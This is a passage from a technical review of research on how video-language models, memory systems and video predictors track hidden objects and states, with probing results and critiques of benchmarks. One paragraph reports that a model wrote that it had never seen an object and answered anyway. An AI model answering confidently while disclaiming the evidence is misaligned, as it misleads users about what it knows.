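Labels for the intermediate states make learning easier. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, transformers were trained with a label for the correct state after every step. The best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on each of 19 tasks, including permutations of five items, with strings of 100 symbols. When the researchers hid more of the labels, the transformers no longer learned the five-item task, but an LSTM still did. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar result for a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning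 on records of short computer programs, Qwen3-0.6B could track permutations of five items only when the records revealed the state often.

Other kinds of network can also learn less than they could in principle represent. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) found this in state-space models, a family of recurrent networks, when the models had several layers and the order of the updates mattered.

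### Where the layers run out

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* supplied intermediate labels for video. It fine-tuned its baseline model, Qwen3.5-4B, to name the ball's position after every two frames, or a quarter of a second, and again at the end. The training games had up to eight swaps in the cup and card videos and up to 30 in the still-image version. At test time, the model gave only the final answer.

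| Game | Accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|
| Cups, 5 swaps | 100% |
| Cards, 5 swaps | 100% |
| Still images, 10 swaps | 91.6% |
| Cups, 16 swaps | 37% |
| Still images, 50 swaps | 38% |

So a model that answers directly can learn the short games that the untrained models failed. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B does not isolate the effect of the intermediate labels, because Qwen3.5-4B is a newer model and its training games were more varied. Stronger evidence comes from the same paper's recurrent version of Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 100% on VET-Bench with the labels and 36% without them.

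Sixteen swaps are twice as many as in any training video, which could explain the drop to 37%. But the model was also near chance on still-image games with 30 swaps, even though its training had included games of that length. The researchers therefore looked for the point at which it lost track of the ball.

Qwen3.5-4B has eight attention layers and 24 recurrent layers of a type that cannot track permutations. The researchers showed the model still-image games of 100 swaps and trained linear probes to read the ball's position from the output of every layer after each swap. The position first became readable about one attention layer later for every two swaps. After about ten swaps, the probes could no longer read it from any layer.

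The researchers hypothesize that the model must combine each swap with the previous result in a higher attention layer, so the running result moves up through the network until it reaches the top. They say that each swap requires one attention layer, although they measured about half a layer per swap. At either rate, the model does not seem to have learned to combine swaps in pairs, which would reduce eight swaps to one result in three rounds.

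The network can learn to track more than ten swaps, however. In another experiment, the researchers trained it only on still-image games, using twice as many as before, with three or five cups and up to three balls. It then answered at least 90% of questions correctly in games of up to 30 swaps, the longest in its training. At 50 swaps, its accuracy was between 20% and 44%, while guessing would score 33% with three cups and 20% with five. More training on these games evidently produced a method that made better use of the same eight attention layers, but it still did not extend to longer games.

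### Box contents described in text

Language models that read about changes have no video to misinterpret, so their errors are better evidence of how they combine updates. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in the boxes, describes a few changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

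A model could keep an inventory of all the boxes and update it after every sentence. Tang and colleagues looked for one by probing CodeLlama-13B at the last word before its answer. Probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But probes for which of all the boxes held each mentioned object scored below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

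If the model had instead applied the changes to that box in order, from layer to layer, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers, but they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole text in parallel, only after the question identifies a box. They found a similar pattern in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but further experiments on how the models handle removals support the conclusion.

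When a text says to remove an object from a box, the model attaches a kind of tag to the object's name, which makes the model less likely to give that object as an answer. The tag applies to every box, not only the one the text mentions. This method works in the standard test because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

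| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat instruction makes no sense, and a person might also hesitate over it. The peach is a fairer test, and the larger model made almost no errors on it. Erasing the tag inside the network restored the missing object in 24–74% of the failures, depending on the model and the situation, which is good evidence that the tag caused many of them. If a video-language model used the same shortcut, it might lose track of a knife that a cook takes out of one drawer and puts in another.

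Other transformers do combine changes in sequence. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to predict the result of a series of permutations. Tang and colleagues describe those models as combining the permutations through successive layers, and suspect that their own models behaved differently because sentences about boxes name the objects that move. A model can find "peach" in the text and check what happened to it. But an instruction to swap cups 1 and 3 does not mention the ball, so a model can't find the swaps that moved it by searching for "ball".

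## Remembering an object while it is out of view

At the end of the 20-minute kitchen clip, the garlic has been under the lid for almost 18 minutes. If a model then answers that the pot contains no garlic, it may have had frames of the garlic in its context window and not used them, or the system around the model may have deleted those frames before anyone asked. The remedies differ, because a larger memory doesn't help a model that fails to use the frames it already has, and better use of context can't recover deleted frames.

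### Unused and dropped evidence

Suppose a model receives the whole recorded clip at one frame per second. About 60 frames show garlic in an open pot, and they account for 4,200 of the clip's 84,000 visual tokens. More than 1,000 later frames show the same pot with its lid on, and their tokens also match the word "pot" in the question. If most of the attention goes to these later frames, the model bases its answer on the closed pot and does not use the earlier evidence, even though it is in the context.

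A live stream has no fixed length, so the system eventually has to delete something. The simplest method is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent frames. With an eight-minute window, the last frame of the open pot leaves at 10:00. If the garlic comes into view when the cook lifts the lid at 9:10, the frames from that glimpse stay until 17:13. At 20:00 the model has no frame showing the garlic, so the system has *dropped* the evidence. Some systems instead limit the number of stored tokens and merge or delete old ones when the store is full. Others replace old footage with a written summary, which might record that the cook covered a pot but not what was in it.

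A system can also lose evidence in these ways from a recorded clip that is too long for its context window. But the file still exists when the question is asked, so the system can look again. With a live stream, the system must select what to keep before the question is asked, unless it also saves the footage.

There is also the possibility that the model never recognised the garlic, or that sampling missed it. If the model did receive the frames at the time, four tests would in principle separate the remaining explanations:

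| Test | Garlic never recognised | Evidence unused | Evidence dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at 2:01, just after the lid goes on | wrong | right | right |
| Ask at 20:00 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Ask at 20:00, with the garlic frames shown again just before the question | wrong | right | right |
| Ask at 20:00, with every frame kept in the context | wrong | wrong | right |

Real failures are less clear-cut, because a model may recognise an object in some frames and not others. Still, most studies of memory in video-language models run only one or two of these tests, which limits what their results can show.

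### Objects the camera has turned away from

In egocentric video, objects often disappear because the camera wearer turns around. Nothing covers them, so this situation falls outside the four cases that Shamsian and colleagues defined. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Context?* (Ravi, Sarch and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for it called Disjoint-3DQA, with 5,399 questions about computer-generated indoor scenes in which only the camera moves. Each question concerns two objects that never appear in the same frame. For example, a sofa might appear early in the video and a window much later, and the model has to identify which side of the window the sofa is on.

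People scored 94.0%, and GPT-4o, the best of seven models, scored 65.6%. These scores are average grades that a language model gave the written answers, not the share of correct answers. General knowledge made some questions easier, such as whether a vase is smaller than a couch. Models struggled most with directions and with whether one object would fit on another.

Ravi and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy fell from 60% to 30% as the time between the two sightings grew. Their detailed results, however, plot accuracy against the distance between the objects, and show a marked drop beyond 20 metres, where the objects are usually in different rooms. A longer distance usually means more time between sightings but also a longer camera path to reconstruct, so the decline can't be attributed to time alone.

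Circling the relevant objects in the frames raised GPT-4o's score by 2.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's by 9.3, so some of the models' errors came from failing to identify which object the question referred to. Giving GPT-4o the true positions and sizes of the objects as text raised its score from 65.6% to 83.2%. The model could evidently do most of the comparisons once it had the numbers, but it was poor at working out the layout of the rooms from separate views.

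A person could remember the sofa perfectly and still give the wrong side because they misjudged how far the camera had turned. To test memory on its own, Ravi and colleagues could have asked about the sofa's colour after the same delay. They could also have asked about two objects that appeared together in one early frame, which would keep the delay but remove the need to combine views.

### Whole scenes and the position of the evidence

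SceneBench, introduced in *Seeing the Scene Matters*, asks questions about whole scenes, meaning stretches of video in which the setting and the subject stay consistent. The evidence for an answer can lie in several separate parts of a long video. The researchers interpret the low scores as forgetting, but the paper's supplement gives reason to doubt this. On questions about the picture, accuracy was 24.1% with 16 frames and 24.5% with 128. In a 46-minute video, 128 frames are more than 21 seconds apart, so the model may never have received much of the evidence. Almost two-thirds of the questions also require less than 250 seconds of footage, so most do not cover very long periods.

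*Seeing the Scene Matters* also introduces Scene-RAG, a retrieval system that finds relevant scenes and passes them to a language model. The conference abstract reports that it improved performance by 7.11%, though an earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, gives 2.50%. The researchers take the gain as confirmation that models retain long contexts poorly. But Scene-RAG processes the whole video in advance, so it can supply scenes that fell between the frames a model would otherwise receive, which would help even a model with perfect memory. A fairer control would compare the model's performance when it receives the retrieved frames on their own with its performance when the same frames appear at their original places in a long sequence.

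A more direct way to test whether a model fails to use evidence it can see is to move the same evidence to different points in a video. If a model recognises the garlic near the end of a video but not in the middle, it can see the garlic, so the failure must be due to position. *Video-LevelGauge* (2025) tested 27 models for this position bias. Accuracy depended on position in many of the open models, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro performed consistently across positions.

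A position bias can favor older evidence over newer evidence. *eMEM* (2026), a paper on memory for robots and other embodied agents, describes how people in human memory research recall the first and last items in a sequence better than the middle ones. A model with that bias might remember garlic from the first minute better than salt from the tenth. Comparing only early and late evidence would miss this pattern.

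### Objects a model lists once and then leaves out

La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, came closer to separating perception from memory. A model steers a simulated robot through a building of four to six rooms, receives one image at each step, and records the objects it finds. The researchers compared two versions of the task:

- **With notes.** A program stores the model's list of objects and shows it again at every step. Earlier images disappear, but an entry stays until the model deletes or changes it.
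- **From context.** There is no stored list, but every earlier image stays in the context. Every ten steps and at the end, the researchers ask the model to list everything it has seen. They then delete the question and the answer, so the model can't copy its previous list.

The repeated lists show whether a missing object was never listed or was listed and later left out. An object counts as correctly listed only if the model gives the right type and the right room. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of the objects that came clearly into view. The "Kept" column instead gives the percentage of correctly listed objects that were still on the final list.

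| Model | Final list, with notes | Listed at least once, from context | Kept | Final list, from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90 | 91 | 97 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64 | 70 | 85 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77 | 55 | 76 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 55 | 87 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 59 | 35 | 79 | 28 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 49 | 41 | 56 | 22 |

Gemini 4 Argon lost almost nothing, so a long sequence of images does not by itself prevent a model from keeping track of objects. To save money, the researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini, so the first two might do better with reasoning on.

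The open models averaged 56% with notes and 29% from context. For every 100 objects in view, about 44 were missing even when a program kept the notes. When the model had to rely on its context, another 15 never appeared on any list, 12 appeared but later dropped out, and 29 remained at the end. Much of the largest loss, the 44 missing objects, probably came from perception. La Malfa and colleagues counted an object as seen if it covered at least 200 pixels, but in their check Qwen3-VL-32B recognised only half of the objects that covered 200 to 400 pixels.

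Even the 12 objects that dropped out may not have been forgotten. Forgetting typically makes recall fall as the delay grows, and *eMEM* includes this pattern among its proposed tests. La Malfa and colleagues measured how many objects were still on the list 10 and 30 steps after the model first wrote them down. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still listed 70% after 10 steps and 69% after 30, while GPT-6 Sol listed 84% and 81%. Most of the loss had already happened by the first repeat, and none of the ten models lost more than six percentage points between steps 10 and 30.

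This looks more like a model writing an incomplete list each time, with different omissions, than like fading memory. The results for larger buildings also fit this explanation. In schools, which averaged 205 objects, open models kept 65% of what they had listed, compared with 75–76% in the other buildings, which averaged 91 to 133. But the routes through schools were also longer, so delay could have contributed. Asking about one object at a time, such as whether there was a kettle in the staff room, would show whether a model still had information about objects it left off its list.

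### What remains after the images are gone

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that deliberately drops images from the model's context. The model explores a real indoor scene by moving between photographs, with up to 40 moves, and then answers several questions about where objects are. Only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones stay in the context, along with a text record of every move that includes the model's position and direction.

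The researchers tested six leading models on the same random 40-move routes and questions, giving them either all the photographs from a route or only the first and the last eight. With fewer photographs, GPT-6.1 Terra's score fell from 61.4% to 37.8% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 70.1% to 61.7%. The other four models lost between 7.5 and 18.6 points. The models never received the missing photographs, so the drop measures how much those photographs helped, not how well a model remembers something it has processed.

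Liu, Li and colleagues measured memory by questioning two models again after the models had explored on their own. For every object mentioned in the questions, each model had to say whether it knew where the object was and, if so, give its position.

| State of the object's images | GPT-6.1 Terra: gave a position | Median error | Claude Haiku 5.5: gave a position | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
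| Still in the context | 91.4% of 736 | 0.42 m | 90.8% of 633 | 0.50 m |
| Seen, then dropped | 14.6% of 171 | 1.42 m | 47.2% of 36 | 2.06 m |
| Never seen | 18.3% of 82 | 1.93 m | 29.7% of 320 | 2.39 m |

Terra gave a position slightly less often for objects it had seen and lost than for objects it had never seen, so by this measure, seeing an object earlier made almost no difference. Haiku seems to have remembered more, but this result is based on positions for only 17 of 36 objects. Only six of those positions were in the right quarter of the space around the starting point, not much better than the one in four expected from guessing.

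Failure to perceive the objects is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers showed the models all the photographs from an efficient route at once, Terra located 97.7% of the objects and Haiku 98.8%. A stricter control would be to ask the models for each object's position just before its last photograph left the context. This would rule out the possibility that the dropped objects were harder to recognise from where these models stood.

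This differs somewhat from human forgetting because once the images are gone, the model has only the remaining text to work from. The record of moves listed where the model had been but not what it had seen there, so it could help locate an object only if the model had noted when it saw the object. The models could attach notes of up to 300 characters to each reply, enough to record several objects. Such notes can outlast the images if they stay in the context.

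Claude Opus 5.5's results show that the loss is avoidable. It scored 87.2% on questions whose evidence was still in the context and 83.2% on questions whose evidence had left, far above the 44.1% it scored without any photographs. Terra's score fell from 77.6% to 25.8%, mainly because it declined to answer 71.1% of the questions about dropped evidence. It scored 89.3% on those it did answer, so its low total reflects caution more than false memories. Declining to answer is also better for the user than a confident wrong answer.

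In 37.4% of its episodes, Opus wrote that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. It declined none of the unanswerable questions, whereas Terra declined 84.1% of them. The scoring encouraged guessing, because declining an answerable question earned nothing.

An even simpler test is to change the length of a sliding window. In one robot task from *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), a 30-second window included an event from about 25 seconds earlier, but a 15-second window excluded it and the robot failed.

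### Memory banks

A memory bank stores compact descriptions of past footage outside the context window and brings back a few of them when a question arrives. Scene-RAG is one example. It works in four steps:

1. Software measures how similar successive parts of the video are, smooths the result, and uses it to divide the video into scenes. It discards scenes shorter than three seconds.
2. For each scene, one network computes a vector that represents the pictures, and another describes the speech and background sound. The bank stores the two together.
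3. When a question arrives, a language model breaks it into smaller questions, and the system looks for the ten scenes that match them best.
4. The language model answers from those scenes.

For the kitchen clip, a good bank would store an entry for the minute when the garlic lay in the open pot, and a question about garlic would retrieve that entry however much time had passed. But dividing the video into scenes limits how much detail the bank keeps. The cook stands at the same stove before, during and after the three-second lift, so the software would probably put all three into one long scene. A single vector for several minutes of cooking is unlikely to record that the lid came up once. The system could still retrieve the right scene, but its answer would then depend on how much of the original footage it passes to the language model.

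Building a bank also takes time. For a 46-minute video, Scene-RAG needed 277 seconds of preparation and then about 62 seconds for each question. Its score on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, barely changed with the number of scenes it retrieved. It scored 62.1% with five scenes, 62.4% with ten and 62.0% with fifteen.

A bank can also return the wrong memory. *Never Look Back* (2026) tested an object memory on long streams made by joining separate egocentric recordings. For 29% of the questions from one collection of kitchen videos, the system retrieved objects it had first seen in an earlier recording. Accuracy on these questions fell by 8.0 points when the joined recordings came from different places, but did not fall when they came from the same kitchen (38.9% before and 39.9% after). A version of the system that used video frames lost 8.5 points, so the stored memory may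 not have been the only cause of the drop.

A system can also confuse similar memories, which is different from dropping evidence or leaving it unused. If the memory bank holds both today's garlic and the garlic from yesterday's dinner, the system has to identify which pot the cook means. *eMEM* proposes testing for this error by showing an agent two similar houses and asking which one contained a particular object. Another of its tests gives the agent a partial cue, such as "the mug", and expects it to recover the full entry, such as a blue mug on the kitchen counter at 14:32. A bank that stores the time and place of each sighting is more likely to pass both tests than one that stores only appearance.

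### Stream summaries

A stream summary is a short running account kept in place of many separate entries. Every few minutes, a model reads the latest frames and the old summary, writes a new summary, and discards the frames. The summary stays in the context, so the model does not need to retrieve it, and its length stays roughly constant however long the stream lasts. This method suits questions about what is happening overall, such as which dish the cook is making.

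A summary that is repeatedly rewritten can lose a detail at any rewrite. Once a summary omits the garlic, no later one can restore it unless the garlic comes back into view. Suppose a system writes a new summary every two minutes, and each one includes the garlic with a probability of 90% if the information is still available. By 20:00 the system has written ten summaries. If omissions are independent, the chance that the last one still mentions the garlic is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

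If the first summary mislabels the garlic as onion, later summaries will probably repeat the error because the frames that could correct it are gone. Adding new notes without rewriting old ones avoids losing detail with each rewrite, but the notes grow with the stream and eventually need a size limit or a search system.

To find out where a summary lost the garlic, a tester can read its successive versions. If the first version omits the garlic, the model either did not recognise it or recognised it but left it out. Asking about the garlic while the frames are still available would distinguish the two. If the garlic appears in early versions but not later ones, it was lost in a rewrite. If the final version mentions it and the model still answers no, the model had the evidence in its context but did not use it.

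## What video predictors and generators keep of a hidden object

A video predictor fills in missing parts of a clip, and a video generator produces new video from text or images. Neither answers questions. Both learn mostly from footage without labels marking hidden objects as still present, so they show how much object permanence a network can acquire from video alone. Training encourages object permanence to some extent, because it helps a network predict what appears when, for example, a cook lifts a lid. But the important object is hidden in only some frames, and much of the remaining footage is predictable from the surrounding pixels.

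### Two worlds that differ in one strip

The most direct test, from October 2026, examines V-JEPA 2. This predictor has two parts. An encoder turns the visible patches of a clip into tokens, and a second network, also called the predictor, estimates the tokens that the encoder would have produced for the hidden patches. Xie and Alanwar checked whether those estimates contain an object that has just gone out of view:

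1. They render a ball rolling across a textured background. At a chosen moment the clip splits into two versions, or worlds. In one the ball rolls on, and in the other it vanishes. The two worlds are identical except in the strip along which the ball moves.
2. The encoder receives the clip without that strip from the chosen moment on. It has seen the ball for about half a second.
3. The predictor fills in the strip.
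4. The encoder then processes each complete world, and the researchers check which of the two the prediction resembles more at the place where the ball should be.

They repeated this in 60 scenes, with one decision for every 0.27 seconds of video. Random choices would favour the ball half the time, but a network that had lost the ball would fill the strip with background and score near zero. To check for a bias towards the ball, they also ran scenes in which they never drew one. In other versions, the ball stopped before it disappeared, or an opaque box closed over it and later reopened.

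The table shows the share of scenes in which the prediction from ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes, was closer to the world with the ball. Times run from when the ball was last visible or, for the boxes, from when the box closed until it opened.

| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
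| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Ball in a stationary box | – | – | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Control for the moving ball: no ball drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball, last view simply copied | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The predictor lost a moving ball within 0.3 seconds, kept a stationary one in some scenes, and never kept a ball in a closed box. The other two sizes lost the moving ball just as fast and kept the stationary one less often, so a larger network did not help. Keeping a stationary ball requires no calculation because the last view is still correct, yet ViT-H did worse than a program that copies that view.

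These percentages record only which world was closer, and a small shift can reverse that. Let *a* be the encoder's description of the region without the ball, *p* its description with the ball, and *z* the prediction. The position of *z* on the line from *a* to *p* is

α = (*z* − *a*) · (*p* − *a*) / |*p* − *a*|²,

which is 0 for the empty world and 1 for the world with the ball. Half a second after the moving ball disappeared, α was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. So the prediction still contained a trace of the ball, but too little to put it nearer the right world.

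The way the researchers hid the ball also matters. V-JEPA 2 was originally trained with about 90% of each frame hidden, but the main test hides only one strip. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the surroundings too, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. One explanation is that when most of the surroundings are visible, a predictor fills a gap from what is around it at that moment and makes little use of earlier frames. Consistent with this, when the ball came back into view at the end of the clip in another experiment, the prediction changed only in the step just before its return, where the share rose from 0% to 15%. Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis, partly because predictors did carry a moving ball forward after further training with a similar kind of mask.

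### Where the ball gets lost

The linear probe described earlier found the ball in the encoder's tokens for a closed box, but almost never in the predictor's output. A new probe trained on that output detected with at least 99% accuracy whether the clip had shown a ball going into the box. The output therefore retains information about whether a ball went in, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a ball at that place.

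The encoder's success is not quite memory, because it processes the whole window of frames at once and its tokens for the closed box can draw on frames from before the box closed. It also did much worse with real hands. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to footage of open palms that then closed. A probe detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open and 56–59% after it closed, where guessing gives 50%.

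Two other kinds of predictor failed to keep a carried object. The bigger version of VideoMAE, which reconstructs hidden pixels, kept the largest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not keep it at all. Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts the next piece of a video from what came before, so the researchers measured the probability it assigned to a ball when the box opened. They compared clips in which the ball was in the box with clips in which it left the picture just as the box closed. For a stationary box, the ball was more probable when it was in the box in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two. For a moving box, the figures were 53% and 23%.

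In at least 90% of scenes, Cosmos assigned a higher probability to a ball being in the moving box than to one being in a box that had never held a ball. Without the clip of the departing ball, Cosmos would have appeared to pass. It apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the picture rather than in that box. Shamsian and colleagues' general network also did worst when a container carried the ball away.

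### Teaching the expectation

V-JEPA 2's predictor can learn that closed boxes keep their contents. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 steps on computer-generated scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens, without changing the encoder. After training, the predictor expected the ball in 100% of scenes, up from at most 17%, whether the box moved or stayed still and for every delay up to 2.9 seconds. It still expected no ball in boxes that had never held one.

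The same program drew the training and test scenes, which makes a perfect score less impressive, though the predictor still scored 85–97% when the backgrounds came from natural video. It had also become slow to drop an object from its predictions. When later frames showed an empty strip where a ball had been rolling, its predictions still favoured the ball in at least 65% of scenes for 1.6 seconds.

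After training on natural video with masks that hide a region from some moment onward, the predictor kept a stationary ball but usually placed a moving one where it had last been visible. Further training of the encoder and predictor with masks that cover the same region in every frame let them follow a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but they mostly lost a stationary one.

In footage of real hands, a predictor trained on two kinds of clip learned the shortcut of predicting a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin had disappeared before the hand closed. Adding clips of such disappearances, adding container scenes, and training the encoder as well removed the error in held-out footage. That footage contained only eight closing hands, three of which had a version with the coin removed.

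### What an IntPhys score measures

Many papers support claims about object permanence with IntPhys, a set of paired clips, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A predictor passes a pair if its prediction error, treated as surprise, is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%. ViT-H scored 84.2% on the 360 pairs that Xie and Alanwar used, and 80.0% on those about object permanence. In their own test, however, it lost track of hidden balls almost immediately.

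They then trained ViT-H's predictor on several sets of synthetic scenes to see what would raise the score.

| Additional training | Expects the ball in a closed box | IntPhys score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–17% | 84.2% |
| Containers that close and reopen | 100% | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, without the container masks | 0–30% | 94.3% |
| Objects that never move | 0–30% | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 0–30% | 88.7% |

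Container training raised the IntPhys score by nine points, but training without the container masks raised it by ten, even though the predictor could not keep a ball in a box afterward. Training on scenes where no object stayed in place from one frame to the next still added more than four points, perhaps because the predictor got used to that style of picture. After the training with coins and real hands, by contrast, the predictor handled hidden coins well, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%.

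The order of the three sets without container masks also depended on how the researchers combined prediction errors from different parts of a clip. Their version of the standard scoring rule gave ViT-H 70%, whereas published results for V-JEPA models are 87–98%, so the exact figures may differ in other implementations. Still, a predictor can improve its IntPhys score without learning anything about closed containers, and a high score is weak evidence of permanence.

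Prediction error has a more general weakness as a measure of surprise. Xie and Alanwar also ran V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks in which people had marked the surprising moments. The model's error rose and fell with the amount of motion in the picture, and it was no higher at the surprising moments than the motion would explain.

### Physical knowledge inside generators

June 2026 work on generators seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These three work on a compressed version of the video. To see how the models represent an existing clip, the researchers ran the process backwards, from the compressed clip to noise, and recorded the network's activations along the way. They then trained linear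 probes on these activations to distinguish possible clips from impossible ones.

Probes on WAN-1.3B, the best of the three, averaged 81.3% on new clips from IntPhys and a similar set, InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for probes on the smallest version of V-JEPA 2 and 50% for guessing. Probes on the compressed clips, before the diffusion network had processed them, did no better than chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the network builds up physical knowledge as it removes noise, even though the videos it generates can break the same physical laws.

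This is compatible with V-JEPA 2's failure to keep a hidden ball in its predictions. The diffusion network receives the whole clip, including any frames in which the object fails to return, and the probe learns from labelled examples which patterns mark an impossible event. Recognizing such an event afterwards is easier than keeping an object in a prediction while it is out of view. The accuracy also covers several kinds of violation, not only permanence. WAN may not use the signal that the probes detect. When Esmati and colleagues disturbed its layers one at a time, the early layers had the largest effect on the generated video, whereas the probes worked best on much later ones.

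In November, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) disputed the conclusion that the compressed clips lack the information, since a linear probe may have missed it. Ghorbani measured how much each small region of the compressed video changes from frame to frame, and trained a linear readout on those amounts alone. It picked the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one on its own, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 81%. But it shows that much of the signal was present before the diffusion network processed the clips. If the amount of local change is enough to solve most pairs, that is another reason to doubt that IntPhys requires a model to remember hidden objects.

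Ghorbani also disputes that generators hold more information internally than their output shows. At every step, a diffusion model computes an estimate of the finished video from its activations and the noisy input. If a probe does better on the activations than on the output, the information may only be easier to read there. Ghorbani tested this in models that generate human movement, using equally well-tuned readouts of the activations and of the model's estimate. Adding the activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clear exception was predicting how fast a jumping figure falls, which improved by about 0.08 early in the process.

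### The box that never opens

A more practical way to test a generator is to have it hide something and then show it again. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Before Memory*, found that this can fail before memory plays any part. Their test, MIST, asks for three five-second shots. In a typical case, objects go into a container in the first shot, an opaque cover blocks the view in the second, and someone opens the container in the third. A large vision-language model gives each video four separate scores:

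- **Setup:** Are the right objects and the container in place in the first shot?
- **Leak:** Does the hidden result become visible too early, in the second shot?
- **Reveal:** Does the last shot carry out the requested action and show the result?
- **Inside:** Do the visible contents match what should be there?

Jin and colleagues ran 43 cases on Wan TI2V-5B, an open generator. Setup scores averaged 0.85 out of 1 and nothing leaked, but reveal scores averaged 0.15. In 41 of the 43 videos the container never opened. Usually a hand entered the picture but did not lift the lid. A closed box provides no evidence about what the generator retained, so a single score for correct contents would have wrongly suggested severe forgetting.

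The researchers then rewrote the instruction for each failed last shot to spell out the missing movement, and generated the shot again. This time the container stayed closed in 20 cases, opened on the wrong contents in 10, and showed the right contents in 13. However, the new instruction could name the contents, so the generator might have taken them from the text rather than from the earlier shots.

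A second experiment separated the two effects. Each kind of instruction got five attempts per case, and the judge kept the best one.

| Instruction for the last shot | Names the contents? | Stayed closed | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten after viewing the failure | yes | 5 of 43 | 29 of 43 |
| Only the answer added | yes | 3 | 24 |
| Same sentence tried repeatedly | yes | 4 | 21 |
| "Open and hold" | no | 6 | 3 |
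| Rewritten, with the answer withheld | no | 28 | 2 |

When the prompt did not give the answer, at most three of the 43 videos were fully correct. By these counts, the lid opened in 37 videos with the plain instruction to open and hold, but only three showed the right contents. However, the paper says elsewhere that most lids stay down when the prompt asks only to open. Poor memory may not be the reason so few were correct. Jin and colleagues describe the generator's input as an instruction plus an image or caption. If the last shot starts from an image of a closed box, the generator has no record of the contents unless the text supplies it.

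MiniMax-H3, which generated all 15 seconds in one take, avoids this problem. It opened the container in 40 of 43 cases. Of those 40 videos, 10 showed the correct result, 24 showed the wrong one, and 6 showed an empty or blocked view. Even wrong contents do not prove forgetting. In one video, the generator was supposed to put an orange marble in a tin but put in a different object. It later opened the tin to show that same object, so the video was consistent after the initial mistake.

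Two other memory tests have the same problem. In WRBench, the camera should look away and come back, but the camera passed the check for returning in only 18 of 40 baseline clips. In one MBench-T clip, a piece of candy should break while out of view, but it is still whole when it reappears because the generator never broke it. Trying several instructions and keeping the best video raised scores on both tests when the selection used the test's own scoring. Automatic selection without those scores did no better than the original videos.

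### Objects that should return

*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators on a harder version of the looking-away test, in which the object keeps changing while it is out of view. The 360 reference clips show events such as someone pouring powder while the camera turns away and back. When the generators failed, the object was missing when the camera returned, had turned into something else or was unrecognisable.

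The main score combines a detector's confidence with how often it finds the object after the object returns. HunyuanWorldPlay did best, with 0.58 out of 1. Since the detector is rarely fully confident, even a perfect video might score below 1. The detector also searches only for the named object, so an object that returns in its old state can still score well.

Generators can also score well without moving the camera as instructed. LTX-Video barely moved it, so the object never left the picture. It came third on the detection score and first on a set of questions about whether objects kept their identity and state. The missing action makes memory look better than it may be, whereas with the closed box it makes memory look worse. In both cases, a tester has to confirm that the object disappeared and that the video later showed where it should be.

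*Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) presents PersistBench, a test that checks a model's output against real footage from 360-degree cameras, which record in all directions at once. The researchers crop the footage to an ordinary view in which an object, such as a motorcycle, leaves the picture halfway through. They give this view to a model and ask it to produce a second one that follows the object throughout. The original recording shows what the second view should contain.

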